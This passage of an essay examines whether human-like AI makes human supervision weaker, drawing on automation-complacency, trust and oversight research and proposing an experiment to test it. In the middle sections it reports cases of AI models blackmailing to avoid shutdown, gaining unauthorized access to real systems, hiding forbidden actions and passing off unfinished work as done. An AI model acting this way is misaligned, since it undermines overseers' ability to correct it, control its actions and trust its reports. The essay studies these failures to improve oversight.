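The AI was harder to predict than people in every comparison. The gap was there even when participants didn't know whether a person or the AI was flying, so it must have come from the way the craft moved. Participants didn't notice the gap. Their estimates of how many landings they had predicted correctly were about the same for the AI and for people.

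The study tested only one AI in one game, and participants got no feedback on their predictions, so practice might have closed the gap. Participants also misjudged about a third of the human landings, so resembling a person does not guarantee that a system will be predictable. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt people who say they know what a machine will do, because participants felt equally able to predict both pilots when they were clearly better at predicting one of them.

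### Names, voices and trust

Researchers studying presentation have mostly asked whether people trust a machine more when it seems human. In a 2014 experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, which Mao and colleagues cite, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. In 2016, de Visser and colleagues, including the complacency researcher Raja Parasuraman, studied how trust changes after a machine makes mistakes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that, in this study, trust in more human-like advisors was more resilient.

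This resilience may not conflict with the parents' reaction to Dewey, because de Visser and colleagues changed how human the advisor seemed, while Dreyfuss and Raux changed how human its mistakes seemed. A friendly persona might make people more forgiving of ordinary mistakes but more shocked by bizarre ones. To find out, researchers would have to vary the persona and the kind of mistake in the same experiment.

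The largest recent study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), found that presenting a chatbot as more human-like had no general effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with a version of GPT-4o, usually for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. In the first of two studies, they asked 1,100 people what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, a quarter mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and slightly fewer mentioned its response speed. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness, although 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly.

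The second study used these answers to design more and less human-like chatbots for 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a local first name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot emoji and stuck to the facts. People rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but no more competent or intelligent.

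To measure trust, the researchers had participants decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The average was practically the same for the human-like version and the less human-like one, and the study was large enough to rule out even a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). People did send more messages to the human-like version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people didn't think the human-like version was more capable. The game may also have measured how generous people expected the chatbot to be more than how accurate they thought it was.

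The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased the trust people reported, while in Japan one of the human-like versions reduced it. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and the researchers compared several outcomes, so some such differences would turn up by chance. The researchers call these analyses exploratory.

None of these results measures how often people check a machine. Whether people say they trust a chatbot, give it points or follow its advice doesn't show whether they would still check its work after a month. In several of the experiments, participants couldn't skip checking. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues made people answer every question before they saw the machine's advice, and participants who worked with Morgan automatically learned the result of every problem they assigned. The spacecraft sessions lasted about an hour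 and most of the others were much shorter, so none was long enough to show the slow changes that appeared among drivers over several weeks.

### Training networks toward human concepts

If people judge an AI by what they themselves find easy or similar, developers could try to make the AI fit those expectations. One approach is to change how a neural network represents images. An image network turns each picture into a long list of numbers and treats pictures with similar lists as similar. These similarities don't always match the ones people see. One common network gave pictures of lizards lists close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures shared colors, textures or backgrounds.

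In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed a way to correct this. They started with existing human answers to an odd-one-out test, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. A network can take the same test by finding the two pictures with the most similar lists of numbers and choosing the third.

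The researchers first adjusted a large network until its choices resembled those of people. This "teacher" matched human answers 61.7 percent of the time, close to the limit of 66.7 percent set by people's disagreements with each other. They then had the teacher estimate how likely each answer was for new sets of three pictures, which is far cheaper than asking people. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, so these networks learned how uncertain to be as well as which answer to give.

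The networks improved most at telling apart broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. Before the training, their choices matched those of the majority of people on 36 to 57 percent of these tests, where guessing would give 33 percent. Afterward, they matched on 66 to 69 percent. The networks' representations of lizards became more similar to those of other animals and less similar to those of plants.

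The networks also became better at ordinary image tasks. Their accuracy at recognizing categories from a single labeled example improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them while people do better, which suggests the training removed some of the mistakes that people would find strange.

Announcing the results in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) wrote that the method can make a model "more helpful, robust and reliable." In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Lampinen described the new representations as "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable." The image tests support the claim about robustness. The claim about interpretability is an inference from the representations' resemblance to human ones,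 because the tests measured agreement with human judgments, not whether people could foresee the networks' mistakes.

The best evidence for that inference comes from comparing the networks' uncertainty with how long people took to answer. In the tests with broad categories, the two were almost unrelated for the original networks, with correlations between about 0 and 0.18. After the training, the correlations were around 0.5, so the networks' uncertainty tended to be higher on pictures that made people hesitate. Using what people find hard to predict what is hard for the AI would therefore work better for such a network than it did for ChatGPT 3.5, but with a correlation of 0.5, many pictures that are easy for people would still be hard for the network.

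## Whether human-like AI would weaken supervision

If an AI hesitated over the same pictures people do, its supervisors would have a better idea of which answers to check. But they might also come to feel they understood the AI, and so check less.

### An argument in four premises

The worry that human-like AI would weaken supervision rests on four premises.

1. People check a system less as it comes to seem more reliable and more predictable.
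2. Human-like conduct makes a system seem more reliable and more predictable than its record warrants.
3. A human-like system can still fail, rarely, in ways that its ordinary conduct does not predict.
4. At present, visible and odd failures prompt people to check, and a human-like system would produce fewer of them.

If all four are true, people will miss more rare failures in a human-like system than in an equally reliable but less human-like one.

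No one seems to have published this argument in full, so it is a reconstruction. The closest source is an essay, *Reasons not to trust AI*, which describes AIs as an alien form of intelligence that developers train to act human and appear trustworthy. A person who passes the bar exam probably knows the law, but the essay warns that we can't make the same inferences about an AI. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of research on how similarly machines and people represent things, discusses the risks of making those representations more alike. People might find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's, and developers might copy the biases of whichever people they chose to imitate. The survey doesn't mention weaker supervision as a risk.

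### Reliability and predictability

The first premise has the most evidence. People monitored steady automation poorly in the laboratory, and many drivers paid less attention after weeks with a partly automated car. Paying employees to stay alert may not solve the problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

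A simple calculation suggests that bonuses are a poor way to motivate checking when failures are rare. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for each failure caught, each check takes effort the worker values at $1, and a check finds half of all failures. If the system fails once in 100 tasks, the worker earns one bonus for every 200 checks on average, so the bonus must be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. If the system fails once in 10,000 tasks, the bonus must be at least $20,000, and someone who makes 50 checks a day will wait an average of 400 working days for it. Few people would work hard for a bonus that far away. And if a worker caught nothing for a month, the employer couldn't tell whether the worker had checked anything.

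Predictability can mean two things here. A system may always perform at about the same level, which seems to have made people careless in the 1993 experiments. Or people may know which cases it will get wrong, which should lead them to check those cases more and the rest less, as a good supervisor would. The argument therefore works only if human-like conduct makes people think they know where a system fails when they don't.

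### Does human-like conduct earn too much credit?

There is little evidence that a human name or a friendly manner is enough to weaken supervision. In the largest recent experiment, people trusted a more human-like chatbot no more than a plainer one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless warns that a name, a voice or a conversational style may give an AI's statements more authority than its abilities justify. It cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which faulty AI advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues caused these effects, so an AI without such cues might have had the same effects.

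Fluent language may be more misleading than a name. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answers were accurate. This shortcut is reasonable with people, who often hesitate or say so when they don't know something. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models can present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as real ones, and they can't reliably express uncertainty.

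Fluency may weaken supervision because the models aren't human-like enough. A model that became less fluent when it was unsure would be more like a person and easier to supervise. Flattery is a similar case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which models validated users more often than people did in the same situations, and users preferred the more flattering models and trusted them more.

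The best support for the second premise is that people rated machine advisers that made human-like errors as more accurate and more predictable than equally accurate ones that failed on easy questions. But students felt they could predict an AI spacecraft pilot as well as a human one, although the AI flew quite differently. If people already overestimate how well they understand a strange machine, making it more human-like may not make them much more overconfident.

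Anthis and colleagues offer a way to think about both results by proposing that people's reliance on a tool depends on how well they expect it to perform and how sure they are of what it can do. When a tool behaves as people expect, they can generalize from fewer examples. This saves time if the tool resembles a person in the cases that matter, but is dangerous if the resemblance holds only in the cases people have seen.

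A developer who wanted to avoid this danger could remove a chatbot's name and voice, but changing its behavior would be harder. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports that human-like behavior appears to be the default for AI assistants. It also describes a case in which Claude promised to deliver snacks to some of the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The promise was human-like, but anyone who read it could see that something had gone wrong.

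### How far good behavior carries over

The third premise depends on whether a model that behaves well in ordinary use will also behave well in unusual situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in older Claude models using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

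Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations. That training was enough when people mostly used the models to chat, but not once the models could use tools and act. Someone who knew Claude only from conversation would have had little reason to expect blackmail.

In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the story called it something other than Claude. People don't usually become less honest when someone gets their name wrong, so a supervisor who relied on experience with people would not have thought to check for this.

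The researchers then compared different ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, which at first misbehaved in 22 percent of the test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent, or about 1 percent with almost three times as much of this material.

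Another method achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Although these conversations looked much less like the test, the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

Training closely modeled on a test could make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never used blackmail in it. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A supervisor who relied on the test results could underestimate how often the model misbehaves, just as one who checks a system carelessly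 can underestimate how often it fails.

Some training in good character did carry over. The researchers trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the material was not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through later training.

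Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health," for example one that set boundaries or managed self-criticism. The researchers hoped that the model's character would generalize as a healthy person's might. Adding these stories reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. If human psychology does carry over in this way, a model's human-like conduct would be useful evidence of what it will do next, which would weaken the third premise.

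OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from early experiments in which researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests of conversations and agents, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so each result could be right for the setup that produced it.

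In a more recent and also cautious assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some methods generalized much better than others. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read what a model writes may catch less.

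Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of these attacks, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

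The company had described both faults in earlier reports, so people who had studied the models closely had some warning, though everyday users probably had much less. Motivated reasoning is also a familiar human weakness, and employees sometimes talk themselves into breaking a rule to finish a job. The incidents are therefore good evidence that well-behaved models can fail seriously, but weaker evidence that their failures are unlike human ones.

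Tests with fictional dilemmas have limits too. *Position* (2026) argues that many studies of human-like misbehavior, such as deception and scheming, need stronger evidence for their claims. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. Such tests can't show how often a model will misbehave at work. But the third premise requires only that rare and unexpected failures remain possible, and the evidence for that is strong.

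These failures may not look odd. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes describe unfinished work so convincingly that reviewers accept it as done. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. A supervisor who checks only when something looks strange would miss such a failure, whether or not the model seemed human.

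### Fewer visible failures

The fourth premise has the least evidence. In the study of silent flaws in an agent's code, programmers fixed 50 percent of the flaws that came right after a visible failure and 9.1 percent when a correct task came in between. If those two rates held generally, the average detection rate would be about 30 percent with a visible failure every 2 tasks, 13 percent with one every 10, and 9.5 percent with one every 100. These averages are extrapolated from a small study, and the lower rate comes from 11 cases. The visible failures were also ordinary broken code, which a human-like model could produce as well, so the study can't show whether odd failures prompt more checking than ordinary ones.

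### The case for human-like mistakes

Some writers want AI mistakes to become more human-like, because society already knows how to deal with human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospitals mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterward, and companies use double-entry bookkeeping. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that such checks work because people fail in familiar ways. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, often several together, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Someone who is bad at calculus is also likely to say "I don't know" when asked a calculus question.

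According to Schneier and Sanders, language models don't follow this pattern. Their mistakes can come on any subject, and they state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A company that wants a model's help with a business problem needs to be sure that the model understands profit and also that it "won't forget what money is." Models have improved a great deal since Schneier and Sanders wrote this in January 2025, but the argument depends on how hard a model's failures are to anticipate, not on how often it fails.

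They suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalizing unintelligible ones more heavily. An article from United Nations University explicitly concludes that existing safeguards would catch such mistakes more easily. Neither article tests this, but there is a good argument for it when supervisors can check only part of the work.

Suppose an AI agent gets 10 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and its supervisor has time to check 100. If the failures are spread evenly across all the tasks, the supervisor can do no better than check at random, and will check one of the 10 failures on average. If 8 of the 10 are among the 100 tasks that people find hardest, the supervisor can check all 8 by choosing those tasks.

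A supervisor can look at a failure without recognizing it, and human-like errors are harder to recognize because they occur in cases that people also find hard. To allow for this, suppose the supervisor recognizes 30 percent of the human-like failures they check and 90 percent of the odd ones. The supervisor then catches the following number of failures on average.

| The system's 10 failures | Supervisor checks 100 tasks | Supervisor checks all 1,000 |
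|---|---|---|
| 8 human-like ones on the hardest tasks, 2 odd ones elsewhere | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 odd ones spread evenly | 0.9 | 9.0 |

The percentages are invented, but they show how the answer could depend on the job. A radiologist who looks at every image would do better with odd errors, because they are easier to recognize. The supervisor of a busy coding agent would do better with human-like errors, because it is easier to know where to look for them. Even after skipping 60 percent of the checks, that supervisor would catch slightly more failures with the human-like system, so complacency would have to be severe to cancel out the advantage.

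A supervisor who checks only the hardest tasks will miss the two odd failures that the human-like system makes on easier tasks. One who checks 100 tasks at random will catch 0.18 of these on average, but only 0.24 of the human-like failures, instead of 2.4. Checking at random is better only if an odd failure does more than 12 times as much harm as a human-like one. That seems unlikely if both are spreadsheet errors, but quite possible if the human-like failure is clumsy code and the odd one deletes a database.

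Odd mistakes can also lead people to reject a system that would help them. Fewer parents chose a parenting chatbot over ordinary articles after seeing it make unreasonable mistakes. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if its errors came on tasks described as "easy." But in their own experiment, the amount people would pay for the tool did not fall significantly more after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones.

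Schneier and Sanders face three replies besides the danger of odd failures where nobody looks. One is that a supervisor and a human-like AI may share blind spots. Anthis and colleagues point out that a person and an AI who know and remember exactly the same facts may do no better together on a knowledge test than either would alone.

Another reply is that human-like mistakes can still spread in a way that human mistakes don't. *Human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (2026), an om.co commentary on AI-written code, observes that a person's mistake usually stays local, while a model can repeat the same one in every program it works on. Many of the checks that Schneier and Sanders admire depend on different people making different mistakes. If two people each miss 10 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent get past both, but two copies of the same model might miss almost the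 same 10 percent.

The training that Schneier and Sanders propose could also fail as the training on test dilemmas did. If developers penalize every unintelligible mistake that evaluators see, the model may stop making those mistakes in evaluations but keep making other unintelligible ones elsewhere. Its visible errors would then seem human-like, and supervisors would wrongly conclude that the rest were too.

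### Relaxing behind colleagues and robots

The checks that society uses to catch human mistakes don't always keep the checkers attentive. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when it is shared than when it is done alone.

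Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people are also less careful when they work with a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved around, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student examined and for how long.

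Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were right for the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, 5 of the 24 defects were not marked.

Students who worked after Panda found 3.3 of those 5 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet they examined about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and reported trying just as hard and feeling just as responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after Panda searched as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with a study in which most pilots looked at the display for the active flight mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong.

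The study was small, and the difference would fall just short of statistical significance in a two-sided test. The robot's marks may also have changed how students searched, whether or not they thought of Panda as a teammate. After 240 pictures with every defect marked, a student could reasonably assume that an unmarked area had no defects. Missing a defect for that reason would be an omission error like those seen with screening software, and social factors would not be needed to explain it.

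Still, a second inspector can become careless behind a dependable person and probably behind a dependable robot. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of double inspection by people, notes that earlier experiments found no loafing behind partners who were only moderately reliable. Some people worked harder to make up for a poor partner. So even if a human-like AI makes familiar mistakes, its supervisors might check it less carefully, as they would a good colleague.

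This evidence also counts against the idea that human-likeness is what makes people careless, since an industrial robot arm looks and behaves very little like a person. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags alone and then with either a human or a robot partner. They performed equally well in every case, though those with the robot tended to report making the least effort. A dependable record may be enough to make people relax, even when the system doesn't seem human.

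### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the argument by giving people equally reliable AI agents that differ in how human-like they are. Participants would need to do real work with the agent for long enough to get used to it, for example by reviewing 50 of its tasks a day for 20 working days. They would be responsible for the results but free to decide how closely to check each task.

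Each participant would work with one of four versions of the agent. Two would converse naturally, and two would give only a plain record of what they had done. One agent of each type would make its everyday, visible mistakes on tasks that people find hard, and the other would make the same number spread randomly across tasks. Mistakes would need to be equally serious in all four versions, because people might reasonably check an agent more if its mistakes were worse.

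The researchers would also plant the same ten silent failures among the 1,000 tasks in every version. Five would be familiar mistakes, such as a wrong calculation in a complicated invoice. The other five would be mistakes that a person would hardly ever make, such as copying a simple invoice perfectly but paying it to the sender of an unrelated email. The researchers would not tell participants about these failures until the end, because finding out sooner would change how they checked.

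Researchers would need to measure what participants do as well as ask them about trust. The agent's software could record which files people opened, which tests they ran and how long they spent on each task. Because people can look at something without taking it in, researchers should occasionally ask participants what they have just seen. They should also count false alarms and pay participants to predict which tasks the agent got wrong. The predictions would show whether people understood a human-like agent better or only thought they did.

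Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of picking up a drop in the detection rate from 40 to 30 percent, researchers need about 350 planted failures of a given kind in each group. At five per person, each group needs 70 people, or about 100 after a modest allowance for similarity among each person's results. Four groups would need about 400 people for a month. Anthropic recruited more than twice as many testers for its study of dangerous commands, though for much less of their time.

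If human-like AI weakens supervision, we would expect people to check human-like agents less over the weeks, become more confident in predicting the agents' failures without becoming more accurate, and miss more unfamiliar failures. If Schneier and Sanders are right, we would expect people whose agent makes human-like mistakes to predict its failures better and concentrate their checks on hard tasks, so that they catch more familiar failures for the same effort without missing many more unfamiliar ones.

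Both sides could be partly right. With a human-like agent, people might catch more of the familiar failures but fewer of the unfamiliar ones. The better design would then depend on which kind did more harm. If all four groups checked equally little by the end of the month, human-likeness would matter much less than the agents' shared record of reliability.

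## What keeps supervisors attentive

If people relax behind any system with a dependable record, reminding them to stay alert may have little effect after hundreds of uneventful hours. Researchers and employers have therefore tried letting supervisors experience failures, giving them part of the work to do, and changing what they are held accountable for.

### Failures in training

Trainers can show people a system's failures before the real work starts. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check any reading with a mouse click, but they also had two smaller jobs. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. During training, it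 then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault.

| What the aid did in the test | Students who erred after a warning alone | Students who erred after also meeting missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
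| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% | 18% |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% | 18% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance. By the second, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the trained students, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore helped with the first failure, which in a real plant may be the only one.

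Students who had met faults that the aid missed during training looked up more readings while everything seemed quiet (19 a minute, compared with 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not seem to monitor the system more closely during quiet periods. So trainers have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, and they can demonstrate only the kinds they know about.

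More checking would not have prevented every mistake, either. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners every day with fake threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. This practice, called threat image projection, lets the airport measure how many threats each screener finds. It is also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, since real threats are present in well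 under 1 percent of bags, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

The formula for the ideal cut-off shows how this could work. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a real threat, that a screener's d′ is 3, and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. A screener who minimized errors would catch only 6 percent of threats. If the software added threats to another 2.9 percent of bags and the screener adjusted to the new rate, the screener would catch 63 percent of threats and wrongly flag about 4 in 1,000 harmless bags. This works only if screeners can't tell planted threats from real ones.

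*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four years of records from a European airport. Planted images appeared in about 2.9 percent of bags, and 728 screeners saw 1.2 million of them. In the airport's covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. They found a larger share of the planted images, probably because some of those were unrealistic and easy to spot. Screeners at another airport thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

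Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the images are a useful measure of skill. The study can't show whether planting them makes people more attentive, because it had no comparison group without them. The tests may have differed greatly in difficulty, so the 79 percent detection rate is hard to compare with the miss rate of up to 95 percent that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites for baggage screeners. In the laboratory, adding targets has had mixed results and has sometimes increased false alarms.

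Screeners who only ever see planted threat images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it hasn't planted one there. Buser and colleagues therefore don't regard planted images as a substitute for covert tests, which also keep screeners expecting real threats.

### Giving people some of the work back

Short periods of manual control, which Bainbridge recommended to preserve operators' skills, also seem to improve monitoring. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The rest never took over.

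All the groups missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over the gauges for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterwards, even though the computer was handling the gauges again. The experiment doesn't establish why. Manual work may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or broken up a long stretch in which the gauges seemed to need no attention.

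People give up little by taking over a task for ten minutes out of 90 if they can do it by hand. A programmer whose agent writes in minutes what would take a day would give up much more. Returning the work only to people who monitor poorly would reduce this loss, but an employer would have to count the failures each person missed to identify them.

Supervisors can also do part of the task themselves by forming an opinion before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi from August 2026, recommends this because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think first, in which they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions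 less often than people who automatically received a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to avoid them.

In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, making a judgment before seeing the machine's answer did not help, perhaps because an independent opinion offers little protection to people who doubt it as soon as the machine's answer differs.

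### Warnings and awareness

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students pretend to be doctors and classify 60 tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system gave a recommendation for each sample. It was wrong on 10 of them, always those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. The researchers told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 percent were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy.

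Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more often as the task went on. Those who had read that 20 percent of its advice was wrong did not, and by the second half of the AI-assisted task they made significantly fewer errors on the misleading samples than the uninformed students. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the risk of error is better than emphasizing the accuracy. Their data don't quite establish that, because the group that had read "80 percent correct" did not differ significantly from either of the others.

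The students who received no warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent, closer to the true 17 percent than either of the other groups' estimates. They had apparently noticed how often it was wrong and still followed it.

In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In a third, however, people who had read the warning and received biased advice from the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. In the spacecraft experiment, everyone had received a warning, yet most of those who had never seen the aid fail overlooked the first fault it missed.

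Repeating a warning at the right moment might do more. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after US regulators found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the remedy, a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By April 2024 the regulators had opened an investigation into the update. Drivers in the insurance institute's month-long study had already learned how to keep such alerts quiet.

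European law also relies partly on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design the systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, override or disregard their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute cite legal scholars who object that such laws don't define adequate supervision or the abilities it requires. A company could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning message, but the experiments suggest that much of the problem would remain.

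### Having to answer for mistakes

Accountability gives people a personal reason to check. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But someone judged mainly on how many tasks they finish has a reason to approve them quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who don't benefit from the output they approve.

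To hold individuals accountable, an employer also has to measure their performance fairly. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for how many planted images they find. But a screener who gets several easy images will look better than an equally skilled colleague. Buser and colleagues recommend attaching consequences to individual scores only when real differences between screeners account for at least 80 percent of the variation in scores. Meeting that standard in the last six months of the study would have taken 324 planted images per screener, and 82 percent of the screeners had seen fewer.

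Supervisors of AI agents see far fewer cases. Suppose 100 planted failures were enough for a rough score, as they were in the early part of the airport study. Someone who reviews 50 actions a day, 3 percent of them planted, would need about 67 working days to see that many.

### Patriot and Aegis

An organization can encourage deference to a machine through its rules and training. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which the two services have used very differently. Both systems can track, identify and fire at an approaching aircraft or missile without human input, although a person can stop them.

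Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the target, and did so although the identification was wrong.

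The Navy put more weight on human judgment. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

Yet in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

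Patriot's operators accepted a wrong identification, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to take in a correct one. Training people only to be suspicious of a machine may therefore replace the first kind of error with the second. The comparison can't show which service had the safer approach, because it covers a handful of accidents and doesn't count the cases each system handled correctly. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is unclear how closely it matches the training that crew received.

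### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who supervise AI agents get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning claims and doing the underlying work, and so lose the abilities that supervision requires. Some of the evidence is users' reports that they struggle to stay engaged. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent. Research on whether doctors lose skills is mixed.

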